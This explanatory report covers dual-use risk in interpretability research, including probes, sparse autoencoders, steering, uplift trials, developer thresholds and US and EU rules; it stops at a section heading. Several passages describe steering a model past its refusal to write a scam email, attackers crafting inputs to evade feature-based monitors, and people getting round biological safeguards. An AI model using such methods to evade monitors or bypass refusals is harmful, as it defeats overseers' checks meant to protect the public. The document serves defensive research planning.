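# Managing dual-use risk in research on the internals of AI models

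## What researchers study inside a model, and where the danger enters

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers feed text to a language model, record the numbers it computes in response, and search those numbers for ideas a person would recognise, such as sarcasm or contagious disease. Sometimes they change the numbers to see how the output changes. Much of this work aims to prevent harm. For example, a developer who can tell from the internal numbers that a model is processing a request for a weapon can stop the answer before anyone sees it.

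To study how a model handles a dangerous subject, researchers need examples of it. Someone has to write or collect the prompts, the model may answer them, and anyone can then obtain the published paper and its files. This research is dual use, meaning that people can use it for legitimate purposes and also to cause serious harm. How much danger a study adds depends heavily on the experiment.

### From text to activations

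A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update to each list and adds it to that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the running total as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Attention components mostly carry information from one token to another, while the other main components transform it in place. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

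The numbers in between are the activations. For one token at one layer they form a vector, h, usually thousands of numbers long.

Looking at those numbers one at a time mostly doesn't work, because single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in h. Their working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction. This holds up well for many concepts, but there are known counterexamples.

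Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of searching a network. Researchers can propose a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, for example with a probe. They can also break the network into parts, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then work out what each part does.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The researcher collects sentences that mention the bridge and sentences that don't, runs them all through the model, and saves h at one layer for each. A probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

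score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b until bridge sentences score above zero and the rest score below.

As a small example, let w = (1, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. If a sentence about fog on the bridge gives h = (2, 0, 1), its score is 2 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. If a sentence about a kettle gives h = (0, 1, 1), its score is 0 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5. A standard function converts these scores into probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18 that each sentence mentions the bridge.

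A probe finds only the concept somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a separate network that researchers train on activations from a large body of text. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction in activation space, called a feature. In the toy example, suppose the SAE has learned a dozen directions, including (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The fog sentence's activation is then 2 times (1, 0, 0) plus 1 times (0, 0, 1), and the other ten entries of z are zero. To find out what a feature stands for, people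 or another model read the texts that activate it most and give it a name.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet in work it published alongside the paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and on a picture of the bridge.

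Steering changes the activations during the computation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction of the concept and α sets how strongly to amplify it, or to suppress it if α is negative. Researchers can take v from an SAE feature or the weights of a probe, or subtract the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. With one sentence in each set, the toy example gives v = (2, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, −1, 0). Adding αv to the kettle sentence's activation moves its probe score from −1.5 to −1.5 + 3α. At α = 1 its activation is identical to the fog sentence's, and at α = 3 it scores 7.5, far above either sentence's original score. When Anthropic amplified the real bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. It also mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any question.

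### Which experiments need the model to answer

A probe experiment can end before the model generates any text. The model processes the prompt in a single pass, and the researcher saves h without sampling a next token. Even if the prompt asks for something terrible, the experiment produces only a row of numbers. Training an SAE on existing text and building a steering vector don't require the model to generate text either. In Barez and colleagues' method for building a steering vector, researchers feed in contrasting pairs of texts, record the activations at the last token of each, and average the differences. The model generates answers in the next stage, when software adds the vector at every step of generation and someone examines the output.

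This distinction has exceptions. Researchers can sometimes judge an intervention by how much it changes the probability of one chosen token, without having the model generate free text. And some studies of activations examine what happens while a model is composing an answer, so the team has to let the model write one or paste one in from elsewhere. If they paste one in, the dangerous text is still present, but in the input instead of the output.

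Probing is safer than steering but gives weaker evidence. A successful probe shows that activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the concept (a bridge probe might really be detecting San Francisco). They advise following up with a causal test, and steering is a standard one. Steering is harmless when the concept is bridges, but when it relates to weapons, a team that follows this advice will usually go from saving activations to producing text that could be dangerous.

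### The vocabulary of risk

The most concerning concepts relate to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and to cyberattacks. Few of the underlying ideas are dangerous in themselves. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for removing knowledge from models, defines a dual-use concept as a general capability or idea that is not harmful on its own but that people can use for good or ill depending on context. The definition excludes concepts so sensitive that even asking about them is a risk. Under this definition, "contagious disease" is dual use, while a concept specific to weaponising a disease is not and calls for more care.

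Uplift is how much a resource raises an attacker's chance of success above what it would be with the resources they could already obtain. A frightening document may provide very little uplift if it only repeats what is in a library book. Uplift is hard to measure and needs a separate discussion.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts such risks into many types. Four of them bear on interpretability:

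- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Sometimes it is enough for an attacker to learn that a thing is possible.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has countless options to search through, and experts who publicly worry about a few of them shorten the search.
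- An enemy hazard comes from information that makes an adversary stronger, including what defenders learn and then leak about their own defences.

Bostrom makes a good case that drawing attention to information can increase risk even when the information is already public. This attention hazard is probably the easiest to miss, because "it's all on the internet anyway" sounds like a complete defence. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can backfire by advertising its value.

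### Four places where a study can create risk

Risk can enter a study through its test material, the answers the model generates, the research artefacts the study leaves behind, and published knowledge of how a safeguard works. In an invented case that shows all four, a team wants to find out how an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, represents infectious disease. The project is realistic, since Anthropic found a feature for immunology in Claude 3.0 Sonnet.

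The team's first test material is a set of paired sentences. In one a nursery closes because of measles, and in the other because the boiler broke. Nobody could do harm with these. The team then asks a harder question, whether the model's activations separate an ordinary public-health query from one with harmful intent, and now it needs examples of both. *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread by Anthropic's interpretability team, reports an experiment of this sort. The researchers trained classifiers on either raw activations or SAE features to sort harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons, and they added biology text to the training data for some of the SAEs. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting. Such an experiment can run without the model generating any answers, but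 it still requires a file of harmful prompts. If the prompts contain technical specifics, the file is a data hazard. Even without specifics, a labelled list of the questions that experts find most alarming is an attention hazard.

The answers a model generates during these experiments can also be a risk. Steering the model towards "contagious disease" while it discusses nursery closures will produce odd talk about outbreaks. The same intervention on a prompt with harmful intent could produce text that the model would otherwise withhold. Anthropic's researchers saw this with a milder subject. Claude normally refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when they amplified a feature related to scams strongly enough. Anthropic stresses that the work added no capability to the model. That seems right, but the team in the disease study would still have the text in its logs. How harmful that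 text would be is a separate question. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper, which includes features about weapons, cautions against reading much into a feature's existence, since knowing about something differs from being able to do it.

The artefacts are whatever others can reuse, such as the probe, the SAE, the prompt set and the code. A probe that detects talk of contagious disease is useful to someone building a filter. But its weights w are also a direction in activation space, and anyone who has the model can substitute w for v in the steering formula. Releasing the probe therefore also gives them a crude way to steer the model. The damage is limited because w generally means nothing outside the model and layer it came from. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes its own SAEs, which belong to small and medium-sized models, as having no demonstrated dual-use risk, and that judgement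 is reasonable for SAEs of that kind. Unlike w, a prompt set works on every model, including future ones.

Finally, suppose the team discovers which internal mechanism makes the model refuse harmful questions about disease. Publishing the finding helps both people who want to strengthen the refusal and people who want to get round it, so the finding is an enemy hazard. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating the meanings mixed together in single neurons, accepts that better knowledge of features could in principle help someone design attacks, but holds that standard responsible-use practices are enough. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone with a model's weights already has simpler ways to tamper with it, a point Anthropic also makes, and that a method that requires the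 weights enables no new attack on closed models.

This argument is strong for refusal in open-weight models but weaker for a monitor that a company runs on its own hosted model. Barez and colleagues describe an attacker who knows which features a monitor watches and writes inputs that leave them inactive. An outsider cannot retrain a hosted model, so the simpler attacks on open weights offer little reassurance here. Finding such inputs without access to the activations would presumably be difficult, however. Barez and colleagues still reject restricting interpretability research as such. They want researchers to weigh the harm and work with developers to fix flaws in deployed models before publishing details of safety-critical mechanisms.

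### The order of decisions

The disease team will do best to take its decisions in roughly this order, because each one narrows the next.

1. Estimate the uplift. If the whole study consists of measles and boilers, the estimate is close to zero and the remaining steps are short.
2. Find out which laws, funders' conditions and institutional rules apply, and who has to review the study before it starts.
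3. Sort the concepts and prompts into hazard tiers, which are groups of material ranked by how much harm their spread could cause. This should come before anyone collects the prompts, since a hazardous file needs protection from the moment it exists.
4. Replace hazardous material with safer stand-ins wherever the research question survives the change.
5. Where no stand-in will do, settle who handles the material and on which machines, whether the model may generate answers, and what happens to the logs.
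6. Decide what to release, taking the paper, the prompts, the probe, the SAE and the code one at a time. The measles sentences can go out with everything else, while the prompts with harmful intent may have to stay behind even if the probe trained on them does not.

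## Estimating how much a study could help an attacker

The disease team first has to estimate the study's marginal risk, which is how much the study would add to what an attacker could do without it. The study's subject is a poor guide to this risk, because even a dull-looking file of questions may save an attacker months of work.

### Attacker, baseline, outputs

The estimate has to assume a particular attacker, because people with different skills lack different things. A list of the questions that worry experts could help a lone novice but would be useless to a state laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The disease team should probably assume an attacker with that level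 of training.

The baseline is everything this attacker has without the study, which means the internet plus any model they can already use. Leaving out the models makes the study look more dangerous than it is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for anyone releasing an open-weight model, and notes that most evaluations still don't do it systematically.

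The choice of baseline can determine how much a study appears to help an attacker. Reflection, an AI company, assessed its open-weight model Beam against open models that were already available. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release one more model, but each release in a series could pass the test by being only slightly more capable than the last, while the total risk climbed. A research group planning several related papers has the same problem, and should compare the whole series with the situation before the first paper.

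The team then goes through the study's outputs one at a time: the test material, the model's answers, the artefacts and the published knowledge of any safeguard. For each it asks how likely the attacker is to get hold of the output and use it, and how much that would help. A simple way to combine the answers is

added risk = B × [g₁(r₁ − 1) + g₂(r₂ − 1) + …]

B is the chance of a successful attack in a given year without the study. For each output, g is the chance that the attacker obtains and uses it, and r is the factor by which it multiplies their chance of success. An output that raises the chance by half has r = 1.5, and one that adds nothing has r = 1, so its term is zero. The formula assumes that the effects are small enough to add together and that the study doesn't inspire new people to attempt attacks, as an attention hazard might.

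The hardest number to find is r. No published trial appears to have measured it for an interpretability study. The nearest evidence comes from trials that compare people who have a whole language model with people who don't. Those trials give a rough ceiling for any output whose only value is that it gives access to what a model knows. (Prompts written by experts could exceed the ceiling, because they contain knowledge of their own.)

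### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants received objectives and an inventory of materials but no protocols, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

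The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter, and also with models multiplying it by about 2.6.

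The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so "no significant difference" is much less reassuring than it sounds.

After the fact, the researchers pooled the results for all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Post-hoc results deserve less weight than planned ones, but these are consistent with one another. These models probably gave these participants a modest benefit, and a huge one seems unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as more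 helpful than any single model.

### What it leaves open about 2026 models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models, and a later reanalysis supports their warning. One task began at the computer, where participants had to choose the right starting materials. According to the original coding, 56 people in the model group requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to make the right product. This suggests that the main obstacle was inexperience with hands-on work.

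Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Many had ordered several materials and then picked the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Some failures that looked like clumsiness therefore came from choosing the wrong materials or method, and the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They also concede that nobody can know how many of the others would have succeeded with better advice. The finding should raise estimates of how much current models could help novices, but it is unclear by how much.

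Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) doubt that hands-on inexperience protects us much. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since five people completed the core tasks with only the internet for help. But the other 71 people in that group did not, despite having eight weeks and a laboratory stocked for them, so inexperience evidently stops most people for a while.

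Models can now also do some of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step biology tasks done with software tools, reports that the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one demonstration, a model wrote a protocol for assembling DNA and ran it on a laboratory robot. A trial of novices consulting a chatbot can't measure this kind of help.

### Trials on paper and on screen

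As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, although Reflection says it has begun work on one. The other evidence comes from very small laboratory pilots and from trials that involve no laboratory work.

Uplift looks larger when the whole task happens on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The ratio isn't directly comparable to Hong's, which is based on completed laboratory tasks rather than accuracy on problems, but the gap between them is what one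 would expect if physical work is the bottleneck.

Planning trials have given mixed results. In a RAND study using models from the summer of 2023, teams with a model produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. Anthropic later found a clear effect, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with an unsafeguarded Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. Two laboratory pilots were too small to change an estimate. Anthropic's pilot, with eight people and basic protocols, found no uplift. In the other, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), one more person finished with ChatGPT than without it.

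The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by Reflection that shows how a small study can mislead. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user who scored 56 accounts for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. This conclusion is too strong because the trial had no internet-only group to measure uplift against. The median score of zero is also little reassurance, since one participant scored 56 and an attack needs only one unusually capable attacker.

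### Why the answer changes with the weapon

A team can't apply an estimate for biology to chemistry or cyber. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, provides the clearest evidence. The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans in all four CBRN domains, some with a pre-release model and some with only the internet. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which were which. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise an existing plan.

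Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift, and chemical plans improved somewhat on the operational side but not the technical side. Amazon says it then added safeguards in the areas of concern, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions.

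The quality of the model's instruction was a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated 69% of the sampled chemical content and 68% of the radiological content as expert-level or better, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. An excellent explanation helps little if the attacker could have found a good enough one online, or if the main obstacle is something else. For nuclear weapons, that obstacle is mostly obtaining the nuclear material. For biology, it includes laboratory work, but Anthropic still gives biology the highest priority, partly because a contagious agent can spread far beyond its first target and partly because equipment and synthetic DNA have become easier to get.

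Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so a model can write the code, run it, see what went wrong and try again. It therefore increasingly matters what a model can do without a human attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The testers had not deliberately left a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, over about 15 hours.

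The result has large caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the starting position easier than intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Even so, the risk differs sharply from that in biology, because someone who obtains a working attack on a computer system can use it the same day.

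### Developers' thresholds

AI developers use evidence of this kind to set thresholds, levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers models that can help make novel and potentially far more destructive ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

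OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyber.

A developer may apply the safeguards for a capability level before it has shown that a model reaches that level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic described this as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

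The disease team can use a threshold to judge the risk from the model's answers, but it is of very little use for judging the rest of the study. If the model is well below the relevant level, its answers probably won't help anyone much. If it is at or above that level, an answer generated without safeguards and left in a log file is what the developer's protections are meant to prevent.

### How far open models trail

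Most interpretability researchers outside the large developers work on open-weight models because they need access to the activations. An attacker can download the same model and remove its safeguards, so the baseline should include what the attacker could already do with it. Publishing the model's answers then gives the attacker little they couldn't generate alone, unless the team has found an unusually good way of eliciting them.

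Closed models are different, at least until open ones catch up. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains the range. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In simulated attacks on whole networks the gap was about seven months, but AISI treats that figure as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis from the research group Epoch AI, found that the newer GLM-5.3 performed about as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months before. The two groups used different measures, so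 the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

If these estimates are right, an answer to a cyber question from a closed frontier model without safeguards loses much of its marginal value to an attacker in about six months. A team that sets its baseline when designing a study should check it again before publishing. The gap in biology may well be different.

### A worked example

As an illustrative calculation, suppose the disease team trains a probe to separate ordinary public-health questions from ones with harmful intent. The team runs the same prompts through an open model with 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a closed frontier model whose developer has given the team access. None of the prompts contain technical details. The team saves activations and generates no answers.

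The team takes B from an existing forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. These figures include laboratory accidents, so they are probably too high for deliberate attacks.

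Both versions of the study produce the same prompt file, and neither produces answers. The probe's weights are almost useless to an attacker in either version, because the small model is too weak to help even when steered, and outsiders can't access the closed model's activations. The difference in risk comes from the fourth output. If the frontier developer uses this kind of probe to monitor its users, and the paper describes which harmful questions the probe misses, an attacker whom the monitor would have stopped might get past it and use the frontier model unguarded.

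| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, chance of a successful attack in one year | 0.005% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Attacker obtains and uses the prompts | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Prompts raise the chance of success by | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Attacker obtains and uses the findings on the monitor | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Findings get the attacker past the monitor | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Unguarded model raises the chance of success by | 10% | 40% | 300% |
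| **Added risk, small open model** | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Added risk, frontier model** | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 320 |

All increases in the chance of success are relative. The central figure of 40% matches the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues, and the high figure is close to what Zhang found on computer tasks. The other inputs, except B, are guesses.

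In the central column, the prompts contribute 5% × 1% = 0.05%. For the small model that is the whole sum, and multiplying it by a B of 0.3% gives an added risk of about 1 in 670,000. For the frontier model, the findings on the monitor add 5% × 25% × 40% = 0.5%, which brings the total to 0.55% and makes the added risk 11 times that of the small model.

If the prompts did contain technical details, and would raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% instead of 1%, the prompts alone would contribute 5% × 20% = 1%. The study on the small model would then carry an added risk of 1 in 33,000, which is higher than the risk from the frontier study with the milder prompts. A weak base model does not make a dangerous prompt file any safer, so prompts need hazard tiers of their own, whatever model they are for. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has argued that a weak base model makes release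 safe, which may be true of a probe or an SAE.

### Are such estimates too uncertain to use?

A sceptic could fairly point out that the frontier estimate runs from 1 in 330 million to 1 in 320, a factor of about a million. Expert judgement won't necessarily narrow that range. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out. The median guess for the group with models was 27%, but the actual figure was 5.2%. Virologists, who know most about the work, did worst, with a median guess of 40%. If specialists can be that wrong about a trial already under way, their guesses about an attacker's use of an unpublished paper can't be worth much.

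This is a good reason to distrust the final figure but a weaker reason to skip the calculation, because many of the team's decisions don't depend on that figure. One such decision is whether to publish the details of what the monitor misses. In the central case, those details account for ten elevenths of the added risk. Different inputs would change the fraction, but under this model none would make publishing the details safer than leaving them out. The team can weigh the added risk against what readers would lose without the details.

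B, the most uncertain input, often cancels out when the team compares a study's benefit with its risk. If a better monitor lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by some percentage, that benefit is a fraction of B, and so is the added risk. In the central case, the frontier study does more good than harm if it lowers that chance by more than 0.55%, whether B is 0.005% or 1%. The team still has to guess at the benefit, and researchers tend to overestimate the benefits of their own work. But the question is now whether a monitor is likely to stop about one attack in 200, and people who run monitors can help answer that.

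The estimate works badly as an approval threshold. If a reviewer approved every study below one in a million, a team could get almost any study approved by slightly lowering each input. Gupta and colleagues fixed their criteria before collecting data to prevent this kind of after-the-fact rationalisation. The disease team could do the same by having someone outside the project write down the inputs before the experiment starts. If the high end of the range would be unacceptable and no easy change would lower it, the sensible course is to plan for the high end, as Anthropic did when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a would-be weapon builder.

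## Which rules apply and who reviews a study

The disease team uses its own judgement to estimate risk, but it cannot make every decision itself. It should check the law first, then the conditions of its funder and institution, the model provider's terms, its laboratory's policy, and finally the requirements of its intended publication venue. Hardly any of the people who wrote these rules had interpretability in mind. Most of the rules control organisms, equipment or the release of a model, so a study of text and activations can comply with all of them and still produce a file that nobody should circulate.

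### United States policy on biological research

In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 suspended federally funded research that might make a biological agent more dangerous. It also directed the White House to revise or replace the 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on July 20. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research with a biological agent falls under the ban if it could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven listed outcomes, such as an agent that spreads more easily. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still receive federal funding, but an independent federal body must review it first.

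The older policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's summary, the new one potentially applies to any biological agent, so a team can no longer clear itself by looking up a name. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the review bodies exist. (Mondaq gives agencies 120 days for the guidance. The policy itself gives them 180, and sets 120 days for a list of foreign "entities of concern".)

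The most important exemption for a study of text and activations is the one for purely computational research. The policy does not prohibit such research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern (a country, institution or person). The disease team is therefore more likely to have a problem because of a foreign collaborator than because of its subject. The exemption does not cover proposals that include plans to make or modify such an agent in a laboratory, even if the idea came from a computer.

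It is also doubtful whether the team is doing life sciences research. The policy's definition, reproduced on the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, covers the study of living organisms, viruses and their products, and includes bioinformatics. Training an SAE on a model of protein sequences would probably count, but recording how a language model represents a nursery closure probably wouldn't, because the team would be studying the model. The agencies' guidance may settle the question.

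No single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. The main source of enforceable penalties is the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. A White House policy of November 5, 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences money to use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesis machines, so a team that buys neither has no obligations under it.

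### Export controls and nuclear weapons information

Two other areas of US law, both written with engineers and weapons scientists in mind, can apply to a text file. Export regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use controlled goods, some of which are relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Emailing such information abroad is an export, and showing it to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as one.

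Most academic work falls outside these export controls because they exclude published information and the results of fundamental research that a team intends to publish. If the disease team decides to withhold its prompts that express harmful intent, it no longer intends to publish them, so the exclusion for fundamental research may not cover them. This hardly matters if the prompts contain no technical specifics, since they then contain no controlled technology. If they do contain specifics, the team should talk to its institution's export-control office before a foreign co-author opens the file. Saved activations seem unlikely to count as controlled technology unless someone could reconstruct the controlled text from them.

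The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data. The 1954 Act that replaced it revised the definition, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons that the government has not declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it can belong to the category without any official having decided to classify it. The government has argued that this applies even to what private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The higher courts never ruled on the question.

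A team can't assume that a model trained on public text will produce only unclassified answers. The team can't easily check them, because much of the detailed guidance on what is classified is not public. For nearly every interpretability team, the sensible course is to leave weapon design out of the prompts and the answers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on companies that provide models posing systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that these companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the EU AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk. A university group that downloads a model and trains a probe on its activations is not normally a provider, so these duties don't apply to it. The Act also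 exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A team that retrains a model and releases the result should check again whether the duties apply to it.

The EU's export rules come closer to covering the disease team's prompt file. Like the American rules, they control technology as well as goods, with exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

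### Funders and institutions

US biology policy usually applies to researchers as a condition of a grant. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, announced the new policy to grant applicants on July 28. An institution that receives any federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including privately funded projects. A computer scientist at a university with a medical school may therefore receive a form about pathogens.

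Before applying for federal life sciences money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project meets the definitions in the United States Government's policy and attest to the answer in writing. The government tells researchers to consider "informational" risks as well as biological and physical ones. This is the part of the policy closest to the hazards of a prompt file, but it still concerns research on biological agents. The policy presumably doesn't prohibit the disease team's study.

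The team may find that no committee will review the study. Institutional review boards protect human participants, and a study that runs existing text through a model has none. Biosafety committees oversee laboratory work. If both decline, the team should ask its department to name someone to review the information hazard, because a letter confirming that the study needs no ethics approval doesn't mean that anyone has assessed that hazard.

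### Model providers

If the team uses a hosted model, it has to follow the provider's usage policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models to develop weapons. These policies cover what people ask for and what they do with the answers. They barely cover activations, which ordinary customers can't see.

A scientific purpose does not by itself exempt anyone from the rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described working scientists who had got around its models' biological safeguards. Anthropic didn't claim that they intended harm. People dispute whether safeguards obstruct legitimate scientists too often, but a team that evades them risks its account and its reputation.

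Providers do give permission in specific cases. OpenAI runs competitions in which people try to defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards, with a reward of up to $50,000 in the latest one. That permission doesn't extend to a researcher who wants to try the same thing for a paper. The disease team has access to a frontier model's activations, so it should get its own permission in writing. The agreement should state which safeguards the developer will switch off, whether the team may save activations or generate answers, who can read the logs, and whether the developer sees the paper before publication.

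Licence terms for open-weight models vary. Meta's Llama licences include a use policy that covers weapons, while the widely used Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict what a model is used for. A permissive licence means the contract allows the study, but it doesn't make the prompts any less hazardous.

### Laboratory policy

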